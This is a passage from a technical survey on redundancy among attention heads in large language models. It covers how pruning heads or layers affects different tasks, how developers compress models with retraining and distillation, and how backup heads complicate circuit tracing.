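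The number of examples had little effect on the layer at which GPT-Neo and BLOOM recognised the task. This is compatible with the low correlations in OPT-66B, since a model can use different heads within the same layers.

Sia and colleagues also trained gates on the heads of GPT-Neo and BLOOM, much as Voita and colleagues had done with dedicated translation models. Only about 10% of the gates closed, whereas researchers have removed up to 90% of the heads from some dedicated models. A stronger penalty for open gates could close more than 10%, but the result suggests that a general model's translation ability is not confined to a few heads.

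### Mathematics, code and document search

An ordering of heads made for one task favours that task, but removing heads at random avoids this bias. In *ElastiFormer*, Liu, Sui and colleagues (2024) removed increasing numbers of randomly chosen heads from Gemma-2-2B and tested it on mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval). They measured the increase in loss and how often the pruned model predicted the same next token as the intact one. Removing a few heads had little effect on either set, but as more were removed, the damage grew at different rates on the two. These measures do not show how many problems the pruned model could still solve.

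The contrast is greater for embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search system can compare questions with documents. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* tested E5-Mistral, an embedding model built from Mistral-7B, on 13 search datasets. The score rewards a model for ranking relevant documents near the top. The last column shows a separate experiment, which removed layers from Mistral-7B and only then trained it for search:

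| Layers removed (of 32) | E5-Mistral, no further training | Mistral-7B, trained for search after removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention layers | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 16 attention layers | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 8 feed-forward layers | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 feed-forward layers | 24.7 | 55.3 |

Removing attention layers from the embedding model E5-Mistral does more damage than removing feed-forward layers, the reverse of what He and colleagues found for generative models. When they removed eight attention layers from Mistral-7B, its score on multiple-choice tests fell by half a point, while E5-Mistral loses almost 5 points. The paper's explanation is that a generative model can often predict the next token from nearby text, but an embedding model has to gather information from the whole text into one vector.

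Further training removes much of this difference. A model trained for search after losing 16 attention layers scores only 2.4 points below the full model. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) removed up to the last 30% of blocks from four models before training them as embedding models, with almost no loss in performance. They suggest that the last blocks mostly prepare for next-token prediction, which an embedding model does not need.

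### Choosing an answer and writing one

Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, disabled attention in the upper layers of four models without retraining them. They deleted the queries and keys, so that each token could use only its own value, and scaled the result to keep perplexity low. This is milder than deleting the heads entirely. The table shows average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests and on five tests that require a written answer, including GSM8K:

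| Model | Share of heads disabled | Multiple choice | Written answers | GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1/4 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 43.1 → 31.1 | 49.7 → 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1/4 | 65.7 → 64.6 | 39.1 → 32.0 | 36.5 → 23.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1/7 | 67.6 → 66.8 | 49.3 → 38.2 | 78.3 → 62.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 1/7 | 69.1 → 69.0 | 51.2 → 36.6 | 68.3 → 30.0 |

The multiple-choice average was even more misleading for a rival method, which removed a seventh of Gemma2-9B's heads. The average rose slightly, to 69.5, but the pruned model solved none of the GSM8K problems.

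Liu and Liu attribute the losses on written answers partly to accumulating errors. TriviaQA answers usually take up to 16 tokens, while GSM8K solutions often need up to 256. If every token had a 0.12% chance of ruining the answer, a model would keep 98% of its accuracy over 16 tokens and 74% over 256. After pruning, Llama-3.1-8B kept 73% of its accuracy on GSM8K but only 87% on TriviaQA, so length cannot fully explain the losses. The pruned model may also have lost access to some facts, or it may no longer rank the right answer first.

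Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested a pruned model on the same questions in different formats. They removed half of Qwen3-8B's individual weights, rather than its heads, and used 200 questions in each of several languages. As a share of the accuracy the model could lose, the average drop was 0.21 when it had to write the answer, 0.10 when it wrote the answer after seeing four options, and 0.05 when the test software compared the probabilities of the options. When the pruned model could choose the right answer but not write it, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth among its predictions.

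A solved example in the prompt can hide this damage. In a zero-shot test, the pruned model scored 23.5 points below the intact one in Swahili and 14 points below in Russian. With one example, the gaps shrank to 5.5 and 3.5 points. If removing heads has a similar effect, more heads will look redundant in a few-shot test than in a zero-shot test of the same questions.

The test format also changes which parts of a model look necessary. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed blocks one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU. When they scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, only the first few blocks seemed to matter. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and late blocks also lowered accuracy substantially. They then removed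 single heads from one of the last layers of Qwen3-8B. Most of these removals made little or no difference to accuracy on GSM8K, but some lowered it by about 60 points.

### Long written reasoning

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed heads from four models that solve GSM8K problems by writing out their reasoning, two with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. With the better of the orderings tested for removing heads, accuracy held up at first and then fell steeply, reaching half its original value when 12% to 15% of the heads were gone.

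Mishra ranked the heads by mean-ablating each one and measuring how much the loss rose on selected tokens. Removing a head hardly affects the loss on final-answer tokens, because the answer usually already appears in the model's reasoning and the model only has to copy it. The ranking based on answer tokens had a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.35 with the ranking based on reasoning tokens. When Mishra pruned the two smaller models using the answer-token ranking, they scored 28 and 32 points lower than with the reasoning-token ranking. At 7 billion parameters, the results varied too much between calibration samples to show which ranking was better.

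Bansal and colleagues also scored heads by the loss on answer tokens, which is reasonable for tasks that OPT-66B answers immediately. But their ranking would be a poor guide to which heads a model needs for written reasoning. Measuring perplexity would not reliably reveal this problem. In one of Mishra's 7-billion-parameter models, the answer-token ranking gave a lower loss on the reasoning text but also a lower average accuracy.

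Whole blocks also become harder to remove when the reasoning is longer. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed blocks from Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on MMLU declined slowly, but removing 10% of the blocks brought accuracy close to zero on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems that takes thousands of tokens of reasoning. With two or three blocks removed, giving the model more tokens for reasoning no longer helped much. Removing one block from a related 7-billion-parameter model caused loops in which its output repeated the same deduction or kept returning to doubts about a correct result. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions improved the pruned Qwen3-8B but did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning.

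A pruned model may also need more tokens to reach the same answer. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), pruning lowered a model's accuracy on GSM8K by 1.9 points but increased the average length of its reasoning from 386 to 799 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME problems fell by 14 points. Even where accuracy hardly changes, the extra tokens could use up the computation that pruning saves.

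### Describing the test

A claim about redundant heads should therefore state the tasks, the number of solved examples in the prompt, the form and length of the answers, and which task and tokens determined the order of removal, as well as the score, the tolerance, the order itself and any retraining. For OPT-66B, an adequate claim would be that removing 60% of the heads without retraining lowers average accuracy by at most 2 points on 14 multiple-choice tasks with short answers and up to five examples in the prompt, when the order of removal comes from the same tasks.

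## Head pruning in compression research

Developers who compress large language models often keep every attention head in a layer and narrow other parts of the model. NVIDIA did this when it cut Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 billion parameters and Mistral NeMo 12B to 8.4 billion. These choices depend on speed and memory as well as redundancy, and most compressed models undergo long retraining. The choices are therefore only indirect evidence about what the heads did in the original model.

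### Why engineers remove whole heads

A graphics card normally multiplies matrices in dense blocks and spends as long on a zero as on any other number. Pruning that leaves scattered zeros saves time only if the software can skip them, and finding the remaining weights in memory usually takes up the time saved. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) consider this kind of pruning impractical for speeding up a model.

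Structured pruning removes whole units, such as heads, neurons or layers, so the matrices become smaller but stay dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, the query matrix of each attention layer is 4,096 × 4,096, with 128 columns for each of the 32 heads. Deleting eight heads shrinks it to 4,096 × 3,072, which cuts the number of multiplications by a quarter. Setting a quarter of the weights to zero at random positions leaves the matrix the same size.

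Models also run faster if every layer has the same shape. Xia and colleagues cut a model to 1.3 billion parameters in two ways. The version in which the number of heads varied between layers had a perplexity of 9.1 and generated 51 tokens per second. The version with the same number in every layer had a worse perplexity, 10.3, but generated 58 tokens per second. They chose the uniform version because a little more training made up the difference in perplexity. Engineers may therefore keep redundant heads in one layer and remove useful ones from another so that every layer has the same number.

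### Removing heads that share keys and values

Llama 3.1 8B uses grouped-query attention, with 32 query heads in eight groups of four. Each group shares one key-value head. A query head has 4,096 × 128 query weights and as many output weights, or about 1.05 million in total. A key-value head also has about 1.05 million, so the layer has $32 + 8 = 40$ units of this size. What an engineer saves by removing query heads depends on which groups they belong to:

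| Query heads removed | Parameters saved in the layer | KV cache saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 8, one from each group | 20% | 0% |
| 8, two whole groups | 25% | 25% |
| 16, two from each group | 40% | 0% |
| 16, four whole groups | 50% | 50% |

The cache shrinks only when a group loses all four of its query heads. This rarely happens by chance. If an engineer removes 16 of the 32 heads at random, the probability that a given group loses all four is

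$$\frac{16 \times 15 \times 14 \times 13}{32 \times 31 \times 30 \times 29} \approx 0.051$$

On average, only 0.4 of the eight groups are removed entirely, which shrinks the key-value cache by about 5%. Removing whole groups saves more memory, but a group is worth keeping if even one of its heads is important, so a model with many redundant query heads can still have few groups that can be removed.

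### Removing attention from upper layers without retraining

Liu and Liu avoid the problem of shared keys, because their method deletes all the queries and keys in a model's upper layers and leaves each token only its own value. If $z$ is the residual stream and $M$ its normalised version, the layer computes

$$t = z + \alpha\, M W_v W_o$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 for each layer. These layers no longer have to store keys and values for later tokens. At $\alpha = 0$ the attention layer adds nothing, and one can delete its value and output weights too.

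They chose the upper layers because the vectors of different tokens are more alike there, so attention has less to distinguish. They also tested this choice by removing queries and keys from eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with $\alpha = 1$. The intact model averaged 65.6% accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 60.4% after removal from the top eight layers and 32.7% after removal from the bottom eight. Choosing layers by He and colleagues' cosine score gave 58.6%. This comparison is not entirely fair to the score, because He and colleagues remove the whole attention layer, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$.

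The rescaling is necessary because averaging usually changes the length of a vector. In the earlier three-token example, the two ordinary value vectors had a length of 2.24, but their average had a length of only 1.58. A token that adds its own value instead of this average therefore adds too much, and an $\alpha$ of 0.71 would correct the length. When the head attended to the start marker, its output had a length of only 0.03, so the right $\alpha$ would be about 0.01.

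To find $\alpha$, Liu and Liu start with the top layer, try 11 values from 0 to 1, and keep the one with the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text. They then move down one layer at a time. For the top eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B, from the top down, the search chose 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0. Such small values suggest that these layers normally add little, as expected if many of their heads attend to a sink. A value of 0 removes the attention layer altogether, which was the best choice in three of these eight layers and in six of the top eight in Llama-3.1-70B. Those eight layers are only a tenth of the larger model, however, and Liu and Liu report no accuracy for it.

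Rescaling raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five tests that require a written answer from 3.4% with $\alpha = 1$ to 31.1% with the chosen values. Liu and Liu do not report results with $\alpha = 0$ in all eight layers, so it is unclear how much the remaining value weights contribute.

They compared their method with four others that also need no retraining. These remove heads with small weights, heads with small weights and inputs (Wanda), heads whose inputs vary little (FLAP), or heads with low gradient-based scores, following Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*. The table shows the average on the five tests with written answers:

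| Model | Share of heads disabled | Intact | Upper layers, rescaled | Small weights | Wanda | FLAP | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1/4 | 43.1 | 31.1 | 18.3 | 12.6 | 15.1 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1/4 | 39.1 | 32.0 | 22.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 1/7 | 49.3 | 38.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 25.5 | – |
| Gemma2-9B | 1/7 | 51.2 | 36.6 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 2.7 | – |

The method does best on all four models, but it also removes fewer parameters: 3.3% of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4.8% for the other methods. When Liu and Liu also pruned feed-forward layers to match the totals, the model still scored 29.1%. Part of the advantage may come from keeping the values, which the other methods delete along with the head.

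The effect of pruning on long texts depends strongly on the task. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 12.1 to 10.2 on a test of multi-document question answering, but from 68.7 to 14.5 on a test of code completion. The pruned model processed texts of 1,024 tokens 4% faster and texts of 65,536 tokens 17% faster. The speedup is larger for longer texts because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length.

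### Pruning followed by retraining

Ma and colleagues removed both attention heads and feed-forward neurons. They scored and deleted each head's query, key, value and output weights as one group. When they pruned each matrix by its own score, LLaMA-7B became useless, with a perplexity of 68,378 on Wikipedia text, compared with 19 for pruning in groups. After pruning in groups, they trained small additions to the remaining weights on about 50,000 instructions with answers, which took three hours on one graphics card.

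They did this for two sizes of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, removing 20% of the parameters. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, with the same gradient-based score for both sizes:

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 63.3 | 56.7 | 59.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 65.0 | 61.8 | 64.0 |

The larger model loses half as much accuracy as the smaller one before retraining and a quarter as much afterward. This is some evidence that larger models are easier to prune, but the pruning removed neurons as well as heads. Both models were trained on about a trillion tokens, so the larger one also had about half as many tokens per parameter.

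Most other projects retrain for much longer. Xia and colleagues start from Llama-2-7B and choose the exact shape of the smaller model in advance, copying the shapes of existing models. They give every layer, head, neuron and dimension of the residual stream a switch, then train the switches and the weights together. If a layer should keep $H_T$ heads and its switches are $z_1, z_2, \dots$, they add the penalty

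$$\lambda\Bigl(\sum_h z_h - H_T\Bigr) + \phi\Bigl(\sum_h z_h - H_T\Bigr)^2$$

to the loss and adjust $\lambda$ and $\phi$ during training until the number of heads is right. This takes 0.4 billion tokens, and retraining takes another 50 billion. The resulting 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on 11 tests, compared with 64.6% for Llama-2-7B and 52.5% for Pythia-2.8B, which had 300 billion tokens of training.

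NVIDIA's Minitron models are the best-documented series. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, ranked heads by the length of their outputs on 1,024 samples of text, much like the measure that worked best for Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. They cut Nemotron-4 15B to about 8 billion parameters, and then to 4 billion. They retrained each model by distillation, in which the smaller model learns to match the larger model's probabilities for the next token. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, applied the method to models from other developers:

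| Original and compressed model | Heads per layer | Other parts removed | Retraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B to 8B | 48, unchanged | Width of the residual stream and feed-forward layers | 94 billion |
| Nemotron-4 15B to 4B | 48 to 24 | The same | 94 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5B, narrower | 32, unchanged | The same | 94 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5B, shallower | 32, unchanged | Half of the blocks, with all their heads | 94 billion |
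| Mistral NeMo 12B to 8B | 32, unchanged | Width of the residual stream and feed-forward layers | 380 billion |

All the Minitron models made from Nemotron-4 keep its eight key-value heads per layer. For the models in the last three rows, Sreenivas and colleagues did not have the original model's training data, so they first trained that model on about 100 billion tokens of their own data.

### Where developers keep heads

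The two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of parameters, but the narrower one keeps all 1,024 heads and the shallower one keeps 512. The narrower model scored 41.2% on GSM8K and the shallower one 16.8%, compared with 48.6% for the original model. Their MMLU scores were much closer, at 60.5% and 58.7%. The narrower model ran 1.8 times as fast as the original, and the shallower one 2.7 times. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the heads, because the shallower model also lost half of its feed-forward layers.

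Developers may leave the number of heads unchanged because they have little to gain from removing any. The attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B hold about 1.3 billion parameters, or 17% of the model, and its feed-forward layers hold 5.6 billion, or 70%. Halving the width of the feed-forward layers would save more than twice as many parameters as deleting every head. Narrowing the residual stream also shrinks the weight matrices of the heads that are kept. In the 4.5-billion-parameter version, each head has lost a quarter of its weights.

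Muralidharan and colleagues varied the number of heads per layer. They compared 15 shapes for the 8-billion-parameter model, with 32 or 48 heads, and 18 shapes for the 4-billion-parameter model, with 24, 32 or 48, after briefly retraining each candidate. The final 8-billion-parameter model has 48 heads per layer and the 4-billion-parameter model has 24, so within a fixed number of parameters, removing heads helped only the smaller model.

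NVIDIA's Puzzle search can give each layer a different design. The options include attention with fewer key-value heads, a linear map in place of attention, no attention at all, and narrower feed-forward layers. Puzzle trains each replacement to imitate the original layer, then searches for the combination that should preserve the most quality within speed and memory limits. NVIDIA used it to make Nemotron models with 49 and 51 billion parameters from versions of Llama 70B, and one with 253 billion from Llama 3.1 405B. Some blocks of these models have no attention layer. This fits He and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-70B can lose many attention layers, but Puzzle favours changes that save time and memory, and the finished model is again retrained.

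Other developers use fewer full-attention layers from the start. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six attention layers attend only to recent tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. Four of the 52 layers in its 8-billion-parameter version are attention layers. Mamba layers also have heads, and *Minitron-SSM* (2025) reports that removing whole Mamba heads worked better than making each head narrower.

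These designs show that a model can learn to work with few full-attention layers. This is not evidence that most attention layers in an ordinary model do nothing useful, because these designs also use Mamba layers to move information between tokens, and their models learn to rely on those layers from the start of training.

### What success after retraining shows

Suppose an engineer removes some heads from a model with weights $\theta$. Let $m$ be the mask that sets the removed weights to zero, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, and $\tau$ the tolerated increase. Without retraining, the removal succeeds if

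$$\mathcal{L}(m \odot \theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta) \le \tau$$

With retraining, it is enough that some other weights $\theta'$ work in the smaller model:

$$\min_{\theta'}\,\mathcal{L}(m \odot \theta') - \mathcal{L}(\theta) \le \tau$$

The second condition holds whenever the first does, but it can also hold when the removed heads contributed a lot to the model's performance. The remaining heads and neurons may have learned to compensate for their removal during retraining.

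In the Minitron experiments, Muralidharan and colleagues measured how far a pruned model's predictions were from those of the 15-billion-parameter original. For the narrower 8-billion-parameter model, the distance was 6.33 right after pruning and 0.37 after retraining on 1.8 billion tokens. For a model of similar size with random weights, the distance fell from 12.27 to 2.34. The removed parts had therefore mattered a great deal, but the remaining weights were still a much better starting point than random ones.

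Retraining also changed which parts were best to remove. Right after pruning, removing only heads and neurons gave a smaller distance (5.07) than also narrowing the residual stream (6.33). After retraining, also narrowing the residual stream gave the smaller distance (0.37 versus 0.42). The heads that can be removed from a finished model are therefore an unreliable guide to the best shape for a smaller one.

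The original model is also useful during retraining. Muralidharan and colleagues cut the 15-billion-parameter model to 4 billion and retrained it in two ways with equal computation. It scored 24.6% on MMLU after ordinary training on text, which is no better than guessing, and 37.8% after distillation, in which the smaller model learns from the original's predictions. Those predictions depend on all the original heads, including the ones removed from the smaller model.

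Even if accuracy recovers fully, the compressed model may answer different questions correctly. In *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) removed consecutive blocks from Llama-2-7B without retraining it and tested it on 3,498 questions from a reading exam. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 36.9%. But the pruned model missed 305 questions that the original had answered correctly, almost a quarter of the original's correct answers, and correctly answered 353 that the original had missed. The original had been less certain about these 658 questions than about the rest, so many of the new correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Similar changes after retraining might not show in average accuracy, and researchers can detect them only by comparing the two models question by question.

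## What redundancy means for tracing circuits in large models

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out one of a model's behaviours, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Redundancy can make circuits easier to trace, because researchers can ignore heads that don't contribute to the behaviour. But it can also hide heads that the model uses, and larger models have more relevant heads to explain.

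### Finding a circuit by ablation

The simplest search removes one component at a time and keeps those whose removal weakens the behaviour. Most researchers now use activation patching, which replaces a component's output instead of zeroing it. They run the model on two prompts with different right answers, say "Mary" and "Anna", and copy one head's output from the "Anna" run into the "Mary" run. If this makes the model more likely to answer "Anna", the head carries information about the name.

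Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts a component's misleading output into a normal run to test whether the behaviour needs that component. Denoising puts the component's correct output into a misleading run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

Researchers can also patch a single connection. The input to a later component $B$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so they can replace only what $B$ receives from an earlier head $A$:

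$$x_B \;\to\; x_B - A_{\text{original}} + A_{\text{other}}$$

All other components still receive $A$'s original output. This is path patching.

### How redundant heads mislead these tests

If other components compensate for a missing head, the behaviour hardly changes, so the search discards a head that the intact model uses. The backups are equally hard to find, because removing them from the intact model also has little effect.

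Dormancy causes a different mistake, because a head that is idle on the test prompts is correctly absent from the circuit for those prompts but may be necessary for the same behaviour in another setting. Active heads can also have functions that the prompts never reveal. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, that helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776. Testing one year after another showed that it attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

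Duplicated work means that several different circuits can pass the same test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the connections in a circuit as logic gates. Take two heads, A and B, and a behaviour that has strength 1 when both work and 0 when neither does:

| How the heads combine | A removed | Both removed | Only A restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
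| Both are necessary (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal contributions add up (ADDER) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Noising heads one at a time misses both heads of an OR gate, and denoising them one at a time misses both heads of an AND gate, so a circuit search has to use both methods. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, OR gates usually join interchangeable routes to the same result, while AND gates often join routes that each supply a different part of what the result needs.

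With OR gates, the smallest circuit is no longer unique. Suppose a behaviour takes three steps, and each step has its own pair of heads, either of which can perform it. Then $2^3 = 8$ different circuits of three heads reproduce the behaviour, and two research groups could report circuits with no head in common. Removing any one of the six heads would not change the behaviour.

Something similar may happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads respond when the object and the colour match, and others when they do not. Scaling the output of one of these heads could reverse the model's answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect. However, a head that can reverse the answer when amplified may not be enough to determine it at normal strength.

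### Retrieval and backup heads in six sizes of Pythia

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* gives the number of retrieval heads for the name task in six Pythia models. It also gives the smallest number of backup heads that together supply 90% of the positive response to losing some of the retrieval heads. The total number of heads follows from the layer and head counts that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) list in *Pythia*:

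| Model | Layers × heads per layer | All heads | Retrieval heads | Share | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 × 16 | 384 | 98 | 26% | 9 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 × 8 | 128 | 27 | 21% | 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 × 16 | 384 | 105 | 27% | 14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 283 | 28% | 19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 266 | 26% | 32 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 × 40 | 1,440 | 389 | 27% | 34 |

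The total number of heads grows roughly fourfold from the smallest model to the largest, and so do the numbers of retrieval heads and backup heads. The retrieval and backup counts follow the total number of heads more closely than the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but a third as many heads, each four times as wide, and it has far fewer retrieval heads. The number of heads in a circuit therefore depends partly on how the designers divided the attention layers into heads.

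The criterion for a retrieval head is lenient. In a sentence with one "Mary" and two "Johns", a head gets half a point if it attends most strongly from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and the model predicts "Mary", and half a point if it attends most strongly from the second "John" to the first. It needs an average of only 0.1 points per prompt, so it can qualify by linking the two "Johns" in a fifth of the prompts without ever attending to "Mary".

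Many of the 389 heads may therefore matter little. In every model, the ten strongest retrieval heads contribute at least 1.3 logits to a final score of about 4 to 5, so a small group can account for a good part of the score. The other heads still make the circuit harder to trace, because some may take over when the strongest are missing.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) traced how Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads, answers multiple-choice questions. It is the main study of individual heads in a model of that size. Given five solved examples, the model chose the right letter on 68% of MMLU questions, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The small models also failed when the question contained the answer and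 they only had to find its letter, so researchers could not have found this circuit by studying them.

The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions without solved examples, from six subjects in which it does well. For 128 questions, they calculated how much each component directly raised the logit of the right letter relative to the average logit of A, B, C and D. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) accounted for 80% of all positive direct effects. The 32 heads are 0.6% of the model's 5,120 heads.

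To test these 45 components, they ran the model on one question but replaced the components' outputs with those from another question. The model then mostly gave the letter that was right for the other question. The experiment identifies the components that pass the choice to the output. It leaves out most of those that work out which answer is right, and those that make the model answer with a letter at all. Because the inserted outputs came from a run of the whole model, the result does not show that the model could work with only 32 heads.

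Some of the heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. A second group attends about equally to all four letters, and a third nearly always attends to the same one, so neither group can select the right answer on its own. A fourth group, late in the model, may strengthen existing information. The correct letter heads depend on earlier heads, especially head 18 of layer 24, that gather information from the text of the right answer.

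When Lieberum and colleagues removed or patched single heads, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and they had no satisfying explanation for this. The total effects also differed between letters in ways that contradicted their other results, and they suspected that backup components were interfering. So even at 70 billion parameters, a head's direct effect can be a poor guide to what happens when an experimenter changes that head.

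They then tried to describe what the correct letter heads compute. Reducing each head's queries and keys from 128 dimensions to three did not harm performance on the original questions. The three dimensions seemed to represent a letter's place in a list, such as "second item". This description still worked when they changed the punctuation or removed the introductory sentence, but it recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the labels were random capital letters. When the labels were 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore represent partly a position in a list and partly the particular letters A to D.

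### Whether redundancy makes circuits easier to trace

The Chinchilla result supports the optimistic view that researchers can ignore most heads when they study one task. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) add some support from ordinary model outputs in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, where they estimate which part of a given size best approximates the full model's output. In several models, a small part, mostly early-layer components, was enough to reconstruct the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

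The Pythia counts support the opposite view. Even if the share of relevant heads stays constant, the number of possible connections between them grows much faster than the number of heads. There are 4,753 pairs among 98 heads and 75,466 among 389, and a researcher has to find out which pairs interact.

Lieberum and colleagues counted 32 heads in Chinchilla, including only those with large direct effects, while Gupta and colleagues counted 389 in Pythia-12B based on where heads attend. Because the methods and tasks differ, these counts do not show that circuits become more concentrated in larger models.

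Whether redundancy helps circuit tracing depends mainly on its cause. Idle and irrelevant heads leave less to explain, but duplicates and backups leave more, since a full explanation has to include them and the conditions under which they act. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to change one of its predictions. When they kept the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that other heads had been compensating.

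### Removing groups, fixing responses and cutting paths

Removing several heads together can reveal duplicates and backups, but there are far too many groups to test them all. Pythia-12B has about a million pairs of heads and 497 million groups of three. Researchers can narrow the search by removing the known heads first and seeing which others become more important. This worked well for the documented backups in GPT-2 small. Removing a large group can also eliminate the heads that would have compensated, and it gives the remaining components inputs unlike any they received in training.

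Another remedy is to hold the responding heads fixed, as Gupta and colleagues did. In Pythia-2.8B, the retrieval heads had directly contributed 0.89 logits, but removing them lowered the score by only 0.48. With 19 backup heads held fixed, the score fell by 1.32, so the backups had clearly protected the answer. That loss exceeds the retrieval heads' direct contribution, so the method does not simply recover that contribution. Removing the retrieval heads also changes the inputs of components that are not held fixed. Another limitation is that the experimenter has to identify the responding heads beforehand.

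Cutting single connections between heads can show which information triggers a response, but it may also miss the response. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' outputs only from the inputs of certain later heads. The copy-suppression heads then subtracted less from the right name, so they depend directly on the retrieval heads. The backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less, although they had contributed more when the retrieval heads were removed completely. The backup heads seem to respond to wider changes in the model, and a search that tests only direct connections would not link them to the retrieval heads.

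### Attention in attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how a model processes one prompt, without removing any part of the model. Its nodes are mostly features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Its edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another. Earlier graphs held each head's attention weights fixed, which made the contributions easy to add up but left out why a head attended to one token and not another.

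Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and an earlier graph showed an edge from the first "Sally" to this prediction. The edge is correct but unhelpful because it doesn't show how the model found the name, which is the main question.

Kamath and colleagues answer it by splitting each attention score into pairs of features. Let $f_a(i)$ be the strength of feature $a$ at token $i$ and $v_a$ its direction. Apart from bias and error terms and a constant factor, the score that head $h$ computes between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

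$$\sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\;v_a^{\top} W_q^h (W_k^h)^{\top} v_b$$

For "Aunt Sally", one large term came from a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the first "Sally". Removing this feature from the keys of the relevant heads made the model predict common names for aunts instead.

They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. This is difficult when the two features are many layers apart, because information can pass through any head, or none, in each layer. With ten layers of 32 heads, there are $33^{10}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$, possible routes. They avoid this problem by identifying features after every layer, so each edge crosses only one attention layer.

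An attribution graph describes the intact model, so it avoids the compensation that ablation causes. If two active heads carry the same information, both receive credit. But a backup head that is idle on the prompt receives none, so the graph cannot be used to predict what would happen if the main head failed. The graph also explains each attention score separately, although the softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores. For example, a head may attend to "Sally" partly because no other token scored higher.

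In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found heads that used a "correct answer" feature but could not fully trace how the model computed it, because the relevant inputs were in the part of the model's activity that their features did not capture. Patrawala and colleagues also point out that when a block partly reverses the one before it, a feature found in a single layer's output may disappear in the next.

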